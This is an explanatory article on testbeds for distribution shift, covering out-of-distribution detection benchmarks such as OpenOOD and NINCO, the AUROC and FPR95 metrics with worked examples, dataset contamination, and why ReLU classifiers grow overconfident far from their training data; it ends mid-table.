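# Testbeds for distribution shift: out-of-distribution detection datasets, WILDS and procedurally generated games

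## Distribution shift and the parts of a test for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a machine learning system's training data and the process that produces the data it later receives. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings may be used on calls from noisy streets, or a tumor classifier trained on slides from a few hospitals may be used at another. Accuracy often falls in such cases, and the system may give no warning. A testbed for distribution shift creates this difference deliberately, so that researchers can train a system on one source of data, test it on another and measure what changes. Some testbeds contain inputs that a system should flag as unfamiliar, some collect real data from many hospitals, cameras or countries, and some are video games in which a program generates the levels.

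Let P be the training distribution, where P(x, y) is the probability that the training source yields input x with correct label y, and let Q be the test distribution. A shift is any case in which P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. Data from the training source are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

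### Covariate, semantic and subpopulation shift

Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves the correct labels among those the system already knows. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system operating at night, where the categories are familiar but performance will probably drop. The strict statistical definition is that P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x), which means that the frequency of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. OOD detection researchers use the term more loosely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) count any change that preserves the label, including added noise and a change from photographs to cartoons.

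Semantic shift occurs when classes appear that were absent from training. If a classifier knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an airplane, both of its possible answers are wrong. The right response therefore differs from the one under covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that the model should not make any prediction.

Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups that were all present in training. Suppose a company trains a speech recognizer on thousands of speakers with one accent and a few dozen with another, then sells it in a region where most people have the second accent. The recognizer has heard both accents, but most of its users now have the one it handles worse. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this with domains, which are groups of data with a common origin such as one hospital, camera or country.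 Each domain d has its own distribution D_d, so the training distribution is P = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … and the test distribution is Q = q₁D₁ + q₂D₂ + …, where each set of weights sums to one. Under subpopulation shift, every domain in Q also has some weight in P, but the weights differ. When the test domains had zero weight in training, as with a new hospital, the problem is called domain generalization.

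These kinds overlap. A domain may appear in training so rarely that it is almost unseen, and a new camera location can change both the background and the mix of animals.

### What ordinary training optimizes

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model f with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here the loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The average estimates the expected loss under the training distribution, R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)], which nobody can compute exactly without having all of P. The estimate is usually good with a large independent sample from P, and held-out data from P can confirm it.

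This procedure does not use Q. A model with low R_P(f) may have high R_Q(f) because, as Liu and colleagues note, training never optimized it for the test risk. Two models with identical training error can disagree completely on inputs that P never produces, and ERM gives no reason to prefer either one.

Under strict covariate shift, R_Q(f) = E_P[(Q(x)/P(x)) · loss(f(x), y)], so one could correct for the shift by giving more weight to training examples whose inputs will be more common in deployment than in training. This requires an estimate of Q(x), which designers seldom have before deployment. It also fails wherever P(x) is zero, because there are no training examples there to reweight.

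### A background that predicts the label

Waterbirds, a small image dataset, shows what can go wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by combining bird photographs from one collection with landscapes from another. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each group:

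| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and reads only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. In the test set, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), half the birds of each type stand on each background, so the same rule does no better than chance. The background is a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A held-out set from P cannot expose the rule, because birds and backgrounds are correlated there too.

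Trained networks don't follow this rule strictly, but the background clearly influences them. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a common image network, until it fit every training image. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. The network had learned to label even the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so the problem was a failure to generalize to new images. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, ERM gave 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. When the researchers stopped training early, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. The average accuracies of these three networks are within four points of each other, while their worst-group accuracies span more than fifty points.

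Roder and Schweighofer reran the experiment with their own training settings and got 74.9% accuracy on the worst group. When they removed the two small groups from training, so that background and label matched in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, so the networks were still using the birds to some extent.

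Large pretrained models can still have this problem. In the same study, CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, scored 31.5% on the worst group without any training on Waterbirds. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, but did much worse without that prompt. On a different dataset, which shows dog breeds against varied scenery, CLIP scored between 79.6% and 92.4% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the higher scores partly to the many dog photographs in pretraining data, which seems plausible, although they did not test it.

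### Agents, episodes and levels

A classifier labels inputs one at a time. In reinforcement learning, the system is an agent whose actions help determine what it observes next. The agent's policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. As it acts, the agent receives a reward, a number the designers chose as a sign of success. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over that run, though many algorithms count later rewards less.

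A level is one instance of a game or maze. When a program generates the levels, the researcher gives it a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same layout. Researchers can therefore train an agent on levels from one set of seeds and test it on levels from another. Many of these experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that makes actions more likely when they led to a higher return than expected, while limiting how much the policy changes in one update.

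Agents trained on game levels have the same problem as models trained with ERM. Training raises the agent's average return on the training levels, but it determines what the agent does on other levels only to the extent that those levels resemble the training ones.

### The 2016 agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five safety problems that they considered ready for experiments: robustness to distributional shift, side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and safe exploration. All five concern accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of such risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and argued for grounding it in real machine learning research.

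The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. It may have learned in a factory to use harsh materials that do damage in an office, or it may try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it meets one. The paper's authors had also seen speech recognition systems trained on clean speech do very poorly on noisy speech, yet often remain highly confident in their wrong answers. They worried more about confident errors than about error alone, because a confident wrong diagnosis, for example, may never reach a human for review.

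"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two goals for a model that learns from P and then has to work on Q, with few or no labels available at test time. The model should often perform well on Q, and it should recognize when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. The paper reviews the known remedies and describes shortcomings in each. Reweighting, for instance, has very large or even infinite variance unless P and Q are close. It also relies on the covariate shift assumption, which is untestable. The paper describes this as a particular danger for safety because the resulting failures could be silent.

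"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed modest experiments, such as training a strong speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence is well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. This means that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. The transcriptions themselves could still be poor, as long as the confidence was accurate and performance on the original data did not suffer. The paper also called for models that could estimate, or at least bound, their own performance on a new distribution. For agents, it suggested an environment in which the agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimates of transcription error.

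### Five parts of a testbed

The speech proposal already has most of the parts of a testbed. A complete testbed has a training source, a different test source, a statement of correct behavior, a score, and a reference point for interpreting the score. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues' *Wilds*, the workshop version of the WILDS paper, uses three broader parts: the data, the task with its metric, and the split between training and test. The reference point should be a separate part because a score on data from outside the training distribution is hard to interpret on its own.

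An experiment with wildlife cameras has all five. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest. The training images came from ten locations on even-numbered days, and the test images came from nine other locations. An answer was correct if it matched the species, or in some cases the broader animal group, that experts had assigned to the picture. The score was the share of pictures the classifier got wrong. The reference was the same classifier's error on odd-numbered days at the training locations, which was 19.06%. Its error at the new locations was 41.04%.

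Without the 19% for comparison, the 41% might only reflect the difficulty of identifying animals at night behind bushes. Beery and colleagues alternated days because a single cutoff date would have let seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife affect the comparison. They also checked that the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in that mix probably does not explain the gap.

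Correct behavior is often easy to state when experts have labeled the data, but the training data alone cannot define it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels were each enough to separate the two classes. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around. People call this a mistake because they intended it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favored shape. Someone therefore has to specify which rule should carry over to new data before a test can show that a network failed to learn it.

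Choosing the two sources involves a trade-off. An artificial shift like the one in Waterbirds isolates a single cause, so the result is easy to interpret, but it may be a shift that no deployed system would face. Koh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested at night, although any sensible developer would have collected both kinds of photograph. Success on artificial shifts also does not always transfer to real ones. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on real satellite images. A testbed must also use shifts that a model could reasonably be expected to handle, since no model can generalize to arbitrary shifts.

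Three families of testbeds fill in the five parts differently. Researchers use OOD detection datasets to test whether a system can notice a shift. They mix familiar inputs with foreign ones and check whether some score distinguishes them. This corresponds to the 2016 demand that a model recognize when it is in unfamiliar conditions. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from fields such as medicine and conservation, is used to measure whether a model stays accurate under the kinds of shift that occur in practice. Researchers use the procedurally generated games CoinRun and Procgen to test whether an agent's skills carry over to levels it has never played. Modified versions of such games can also show whether the agent still pursues the intended goal. An agent may run and jump as well as ever on a new level but head for something its designers never meant to reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

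## How out-of-distribution detection datasets are built and scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to tell whether an image belongs to one of the classes that a classifier has learned. It gives each image a score, such as the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class, and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the image as OOD. Researchers usually build the test by combining existing datasets, which takes less work than collecting new images. However, the "correct" answer for an image then depends on which dataset it came from, regardless of what the image shows.

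### From existing datasets to a test

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared benchmark and code library, describes the common procedure. Researchers first choose one whole dataset as in-distribution (ID). CIFAR-10, for example, holds 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and the classifier trains on 50,000 of them. The researchers then look for datasets that have none of these classes, such as SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every SVHN image counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), and every CIFAR-10 test image counts as ID.

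Two datasets with different class names can still contain the same things, so the next step is to remove images from the OOD dataset that show an ID class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged second version of OpenOOD, left out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection, because they overlapped with CIFAR. It also left out 1,305 images from Places365, a collection of scenes. The overlap grows with the number of ID classes. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Yang, Wang and colleagues removed 2,502 images from Tiny ImageNet.

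The remaining OOD datasets are divided into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which hardly resemble it. If CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. The first version of OpenOOD defines near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. A detector can therefore do well on far-OOD images by reacting to their style, even if it is poor at recognizing that an object is new.

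A careful test also uses images that played no part in developing the detector. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers chose these settings using the test images, which makes results look too good. OpenOOD v1.5 reserves separate images for choosing settings, including 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet in 20 classes that the test does not use. Some detectors also train on examples of OOD images. In the first version of OpenOOD, these examples shared classes with the OOD test images, so a detector could learn to recognize the classes it would later have to reject, but v1.5 removes this overlap.

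### The OpenOOD suites

Before there were shared suites, researchers chose their own pairs of datasets. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked through 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them, usually alongside other small, low-resolution collections. Some methods had results only on datasets where they did well, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues. OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the following combinations:

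| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Textures has 5,640 images of 47 patterns such as stripes and honeycombs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small images, so they differ little in style and each is a good near-OOD set for the other.

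ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of those classes to reduce the computation needed. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other classes in ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes the original 1,000. NINCO has 5,879 images that its creators checked by hand. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 pictures of plants, and OpenImage-O has about 17,600 varied images that human labelers judged to be OOD. All four suites remain in use. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector on all of them in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

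### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to images that seem more familiar. It assigns these scores to five ID and five OOD images:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting as half. The five ID images and five OOD images here form 25 pairs. The OOD image with a score of 0.92 ranks below two of the ID images, so it contributes two correct pairs. The one at 0.70 contributes four, and the other three contribute five each. That makes 21 correct pairs, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. A detector that guesses would get 0.5. Papers often multiply AUROC by 100.

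AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working detector has to use a single threshold. FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, then reports the share of OOD images it also accepts, so lower is better. With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the five OOD images score above it, so FPR95 is 40%.

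AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the lowest ID score were 0.35 instead of 0.60, AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, but FPR95 would double to 80%, because the threshold would have to drop to include that image. Real test sets have thousands of images, so no single image has this much effect, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the small share of ID images with the lowest scores.

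FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, also has two meanings in the literature, because researchers choose which kind of image counts as positive. The first version of OpenOOD treats ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, catching all five OOD images requires flagging every image with a score up to 0.92, including three of the five ID images, so this version of FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is 0.84 under either convention. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

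### When OOD inputs are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. Results from test sets of different sizes are therefore comparable, but the scores do not show how many of a detector's alarms would be correct in use.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30% under the first definition. The detector flags 70 of the OOD inputs, along with 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Only about 12% of its 565 alarms are correct, so a person who reviews every alarm would look at about seven ID inputs for each OOD one.

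At this threshold, even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be right. For half its alarms to be right, a detector that caught 70 OOD inputs could flag at most 70 of the ID inputs, or 0.7%. FPR95 does not measure performance at such a strict threshold. But if half the inputs were OOD, 93% of the original detector's alarms would be right.

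OpenOOD also reports a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the mix of ID and OOD inputs because precision is the share of alarms that are correct. But it reflects the mix in the test set, and few deployed systems would see OOD inputs as often as they appear in the ImageNet-1K suite, which has 45,000 ID test images and about 49,000 OOD images in SSB-hard alone.

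### Familiar objects in OOD images

All these scores assume that the OOD images are in fact OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested this assumption in *In or Out?* for OOD datasets used with ImageNet-1K. They inspected 400 random images from each dataset and counted those that contained an object from one of the 1,000 ID classes, ignoring unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Images with an ID object |
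|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the OOD class itself falls under an ID class. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has "hay". Other contamination is incidental. The "striped" images in Textures include zebras, and pictures of table knives often show a plate. Comparing lists of class names cannot reveal these incidental cases. A recent survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes Places, Textures and two other common OOD datasets as rigorously filtered to have no overlap with the ID classes, but the counts for Places and Textures contradict this.

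Contamination makes every detector look worse than it is, especially the good ones. One image that Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss shows a flying fox hanging in front of some oranges. Flying foxes are not an ImageNet-1K class, but oranges are. A strong classifier recognized the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted the image as a missed OOD input. A weaker classifier guessed with low confidence that the animal was a squirrel monkey, and got credit for detecting an OOD image.

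Contamination would lower the measured performance of even a perfect detector, one that scores every truly OOD image below every ID image. If 41.6% of the OOD set is contaminated, as in the SSB-hard sample, and those images get the same distribution of scores as ordinary ID images, the detector accepts 95% of them and its FPR95 is about 40% instead of zero. Its AUROC is 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79, instead of 1. This assumption is a simplification, since an object in the background would usually get a lower score than one in the center. But SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet suites, so a low near-OOD average may partly reflect mistakes in the test.

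When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, some false positive rates fell by more than half. The gain varied by detector. On Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi, a detector that compares an image's internal features with those of the training classes gained 33.2%, while the highest-probability score gained 25.6%. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between detectors, as well as lowering all their results.

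Their replacement is NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose 64 classes, most of them from the Species dataset, and checked each against dictionary definitions and biological sources. The northern elephant seal qualified because it has no external ears and so cannot be a sea lion, which is an ID class. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because one of ImageNet's keywords for its orangutan class is simply "orangutan". They looked at every image and removed any that showed even part of an ID object. To help them remember the 1,000 ID classes, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses next to each image. They also published 2,715 clean images from their samples of eleven older datasets.

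NINCO is part of OpenOOD v1.5, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it together with another manually checked set, ImageNet-OOD. NINCO's creators chose varied and difficult classes rather than a random sample, and they acknowledge that no one can sample at random from all possible concepts. They recommend reporting results for each class, because an average can hide serious failures. At the usual threshold, one strong detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the pictures of donuts, which the classifier often labeled as bagels.

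### New classes or a new style?

Even a clean OOD set can give misleading scores if its images differ from the training data in style as well as content. A detector may then score well because it detects a difference in camera, resolution or collection method. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) raise this concern in *ImageNet-OOD* about NINCO and OpenImage-O, which draw on sources other than ImageNet.

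Their own dataset takes its OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected the same way as the ID classes. They excluded the 1,000 ID classes, every broader or narrower category, and classes that people cannot reliably tell apart in pictures, such as violins and violas. They also excluded every living thing, because ImageNet's categories for organisms are inconsistent. For instance, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the class hierarchy does not link the two. After 20 hours of manual selection and a 6-hour final review, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes. The result is cleaner than a general test but also narrower, since it has no plant or animal classes, which make up much of NINCO.

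Most of the recent progress in detection disappeared when the style was held nearly constant. On OpenImage-O, the best newer detector had an AUROC 5.5 points higher than the highest-probability score. On ImageNet-OOD, the same detector was 0.3 points lower than that score, and no other newer detector was as much as one point higher. These figures are averages over 13 networks.

They also tested whether nine detectors could separate ImageNet-OOD's ordinary photographs of new classes from images of familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches. A detector of new classes should flag the new objects and accept the sketches. All nine had AUROCs below 50, the level of chance, so they tended to do the reverse. The highest-probability score came closest to chance, at 46.4, while one newer detector scored 26.3. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier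 98% confident in the correct answer, but three newer detectors scored the image as much less familiar.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. A detector meant to find new classes should not flag a sketch of a known animal. In failure detection, the aim is to catch the classifier's wrong answers, so the detector should flag the sketch, or an image from any other source, if the classifier mislabels it. On ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together, the highest-probability score had an AUROC of 86.9 for failure detection and beat all eight alternatives, including the newer detectors.

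Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum detection also makes the intended behavior explicit. It adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet suites, so a detector loses points for rejecting a blurry photo of a dog. Because the OOD sets stay the same, researchers can compare the results directly with those from the standard test.

### What "near" means

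Zhang and colleagues assigned the near-OOD and far-OOD labels without measuring distance from the training data. For CIFAR, they grouped the sets by content, putting objects in near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes in far-OOD. They found this hard to do for ImageNet-1K because it is so varied. They instead grouped its sets by how well existing detectors did on them, putting the difficult ones in near-OOD and the easier ones in far-OOD.

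Difficulty decided the grouping in the ImageNet suites, so it is circular to conclude from them that similar images are harder to detect. In the CIFAR-100 suite, where difficulty played no part in the grouping, the pattern does not always hold. The highest-probability score has an AUROC of 80.3 on near-OOD and 77.8 on far-OOD, so the far-OOD images are slightly harder to detect with this score. On ImageNet-1K, the same score has an AUROC of 76.0 on near-OOD and 85.2 on far-OOD.

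The grouping also varies between sources. In the first version of OpenOOD, the far-OOD group for ImageNet contained only Textures, MNIST and SVHN. Version 1.5 added iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to that group, while the survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues lists both as near-OOD. An average near-OOD score for ImageNet therefore means little unless the author names the datasets included in it.

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues had already objected that "near" and "far" lacked a definition independent of any model. They proposed separating similarity in appearance from similarity in meaning. A near-OOD image looks like the training data but means something different, and a far-OOD image differs in both respects. An image that looks different but has the same meaning is merely shifted. They measured both kinds of similarity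 with neural networks and used the measurements to generate test images. Their definition is clearer, but the measurements still depend on the networks they chose.

Recalcati and colleagues apply semantic similarity to existing photographs, using a scene classifier trained on Places365 and OOD images from ImageNet. The classifier labels images from ImageNet's "alp" and "mountain tent" classes "mountain" and "campsite", which most users would accept, but the usual procedure would treat these images as OOD because neither class name occurs in Places365. The researchers therefore assign each ImageNet class to ID, near-OOD or far-OOD by how close its meaning is to the Places365 classes. This deals with categorical contamination and gives "near" a meaning that does not depend on detector performance. It cannot find a stray ID object in the background, because the decision applies to whole classes.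 The researchers also compared several automatic and manual ways of judging similarity, which produced benchmarks with different properties, and someone still has to choose the similarity cutoffs.

### The same faces with other expressions

Even the near-OOD sets in these suites rarely contain images that match the training data in everything except the label. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call such images adjacent OOD data. In one of their examples, a classifier trains on some of the seven expressions in a dataset of faces, and may then be tested on the same person with another expression. The person's identity, the lighting and the background don't help the classifier detect that the image is OOD.

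To build the test, they take a single dataset, assign a random 75% of its classes to ID and treat the rest as OOD. They repeat this with three different splits. Besides the faces, they use 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. A classifier trained with labels and scored by its highest probability did poorly:

| Dataset | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 70.8 | 88.2% |
| Cars | 69.2 | 88.8% |
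| Food | 78.8 | 81.1% |

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, as in the earlier example, a detector with an FPR95 of 88.2% would catch about 12 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 in-distribution inputs.

Detectors that learn without labels did worse still. On faces their AUROCs ranged from 46.1 to 55.3, which is close to guessing, although such methods do well on ordinary far-OOD tests. They learn whatever helps with a substitute task, such as predicting an image's rotation. If expression does not help with that task, training does not encourage the network to keep information about it. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that when the substitute task is fully independent of the labels, a network that keeps only the information the task requires retains none about the labels, so no detector based on it can succeed. Real tasks are seldom fully independent, and the same methods did reasonably well when the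 researchers split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in this way. The classes in those datasets look less alike.

The usual suites miss this problem because their ID and OOD images come from different datasets or show very different objects, so features unrelated to the labels are often enough to separate them. Splitting one dataset by class avoids that, but the classifier then has to be trained on fewer classes, so the test cannot use an existing pretrained classifier unchanged. With seven expressions, each split also leaves only one or two for the OOD side, and the result may depend on which ones.

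Yang, Yu and Desell argue that designers can almost never rule out adjacent data. A medical dataset collected today can't include diseases that first appear next year, and a scan of a new disease may closely resemble the scans in the dataset.

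## Why classifiers are confident on inputs unlike their training data

A classifier that has learned ten diseases will assign a scan of an eleventh disease to one of the ten, sometimes with near certainty. Part of the cause is softmax, the last step in most classifiers. The network first computes a number called a logit for each of its K known classes, and softmax converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

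pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities always sum to one across the K classes, so a classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The closest it can get is to give each class a probability of 1/K. But it may also split the probability when an in-distribution image could pass for either of two classes, so a low maximum probability does not necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar.

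Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives an airplane a cat logit of −2 and a dog logit of −10. Both logits are low, but the gap of 8 gives a cat probability of 99.97%, the same as logits of 12 and 4 would.

### Confidence far from the training data

A two-class classifier's confidence, the larger of its two probabilities, is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the logits. Multiplying an input by a growing number a moves it outward along a ray. If the gap equals 2a, the confidence is 0.88 at a = 1, 0.98 at a = 2 and 0.99995 at a = 5. If all the training data lie near a = 1, the classifier is more confident farther out along the ray, where it has no data, than it is near the training data.

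Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this happens in almost every direction for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. An input that moves outward along a ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the one with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the rest. Formally, for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a multiplier α and a class k such that

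pₖ(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and this probability approaches one as α grows. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also covers convolutional and residual networks, the usual choices for images.

A common adjustment called temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before softmax. Confidence still approaches 1 as a grows, but more slowly. With T = 10 in the example above, it reaches 0.99995 at a = 50 instead of a = 5.

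Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the logits shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from every example, all the logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

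The theorem shows that ReLU networks have no built-in tendency to become less confident as inputs move away from the training data. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so no image can move outward forever. The theorem also does not explain why a network labels a particular photograph of a dog as a truck with high confidence, since that photograph has the same range of pixel values as the training images. Such errors have more to do with which features the network learned.

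### Three detection scores

Most detectors compute a score from a trained classifier's logits or internal features. For all three scores below, a higher value means the detector treats the input as more familiar.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's confidence in its own answer:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The energy score uses the logits before softmax normalizes them:

energy(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

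The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The airplane with logits of −2 and −10 has an energy score of about −2, while an image with logits of 12 and 4 has a score of about 12, although their MSPs are identical. But the energy score does not help on the ray. If the two logits there are a and −a, the score rises from 1.13 at a = 1 to 5.00 at a = 5, so the more distant input looks more familiar.

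The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and measures distance between features, usually the outputs of the network's next-to-last layer. Let h(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

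Mahalanobis(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance makes distance relative to the features' usual spread in each direction. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. A shift of 3 in the narrow direction adds 9 to the squared distance, while a shift of 10 in the wide direction adds 1. This score can detect an input far along the ray if its features also move away from the training features.

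### From the 2016 baseline to current results

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier gives its top answer, as a simple starting point for detection. They used it to separate correct answers from wrong ones and in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution inputs. They also reported its average on misclassified and out-of-distribution examples to show that it is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed alone. It can still work for detection, because detection only requires ranking inputs by their scores. A classifier that is 90% confident on a meaningless image is badly overconfident, but a detector can still flag the image if ordinary in-distribution images usually get 99%.

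MSP is still competitive, although hundreds of detectors have been proposed since. One of the newest, FOLD (Park et al., 2026), measures how sharply the energy function curves around an input. With respect to the logits, the total curvature is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it evenly. FOLD converts this into curvature with respect to the features, which it first rescales so that their overall size matters less. A variant, FOLD-R, also uses ReAct, an older technique that caps unusually large feature values.

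The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of the four OpenOOD suites. Park and colleagues took the figures for the older detectors from OpenOOD v1.5.

| Near / far AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
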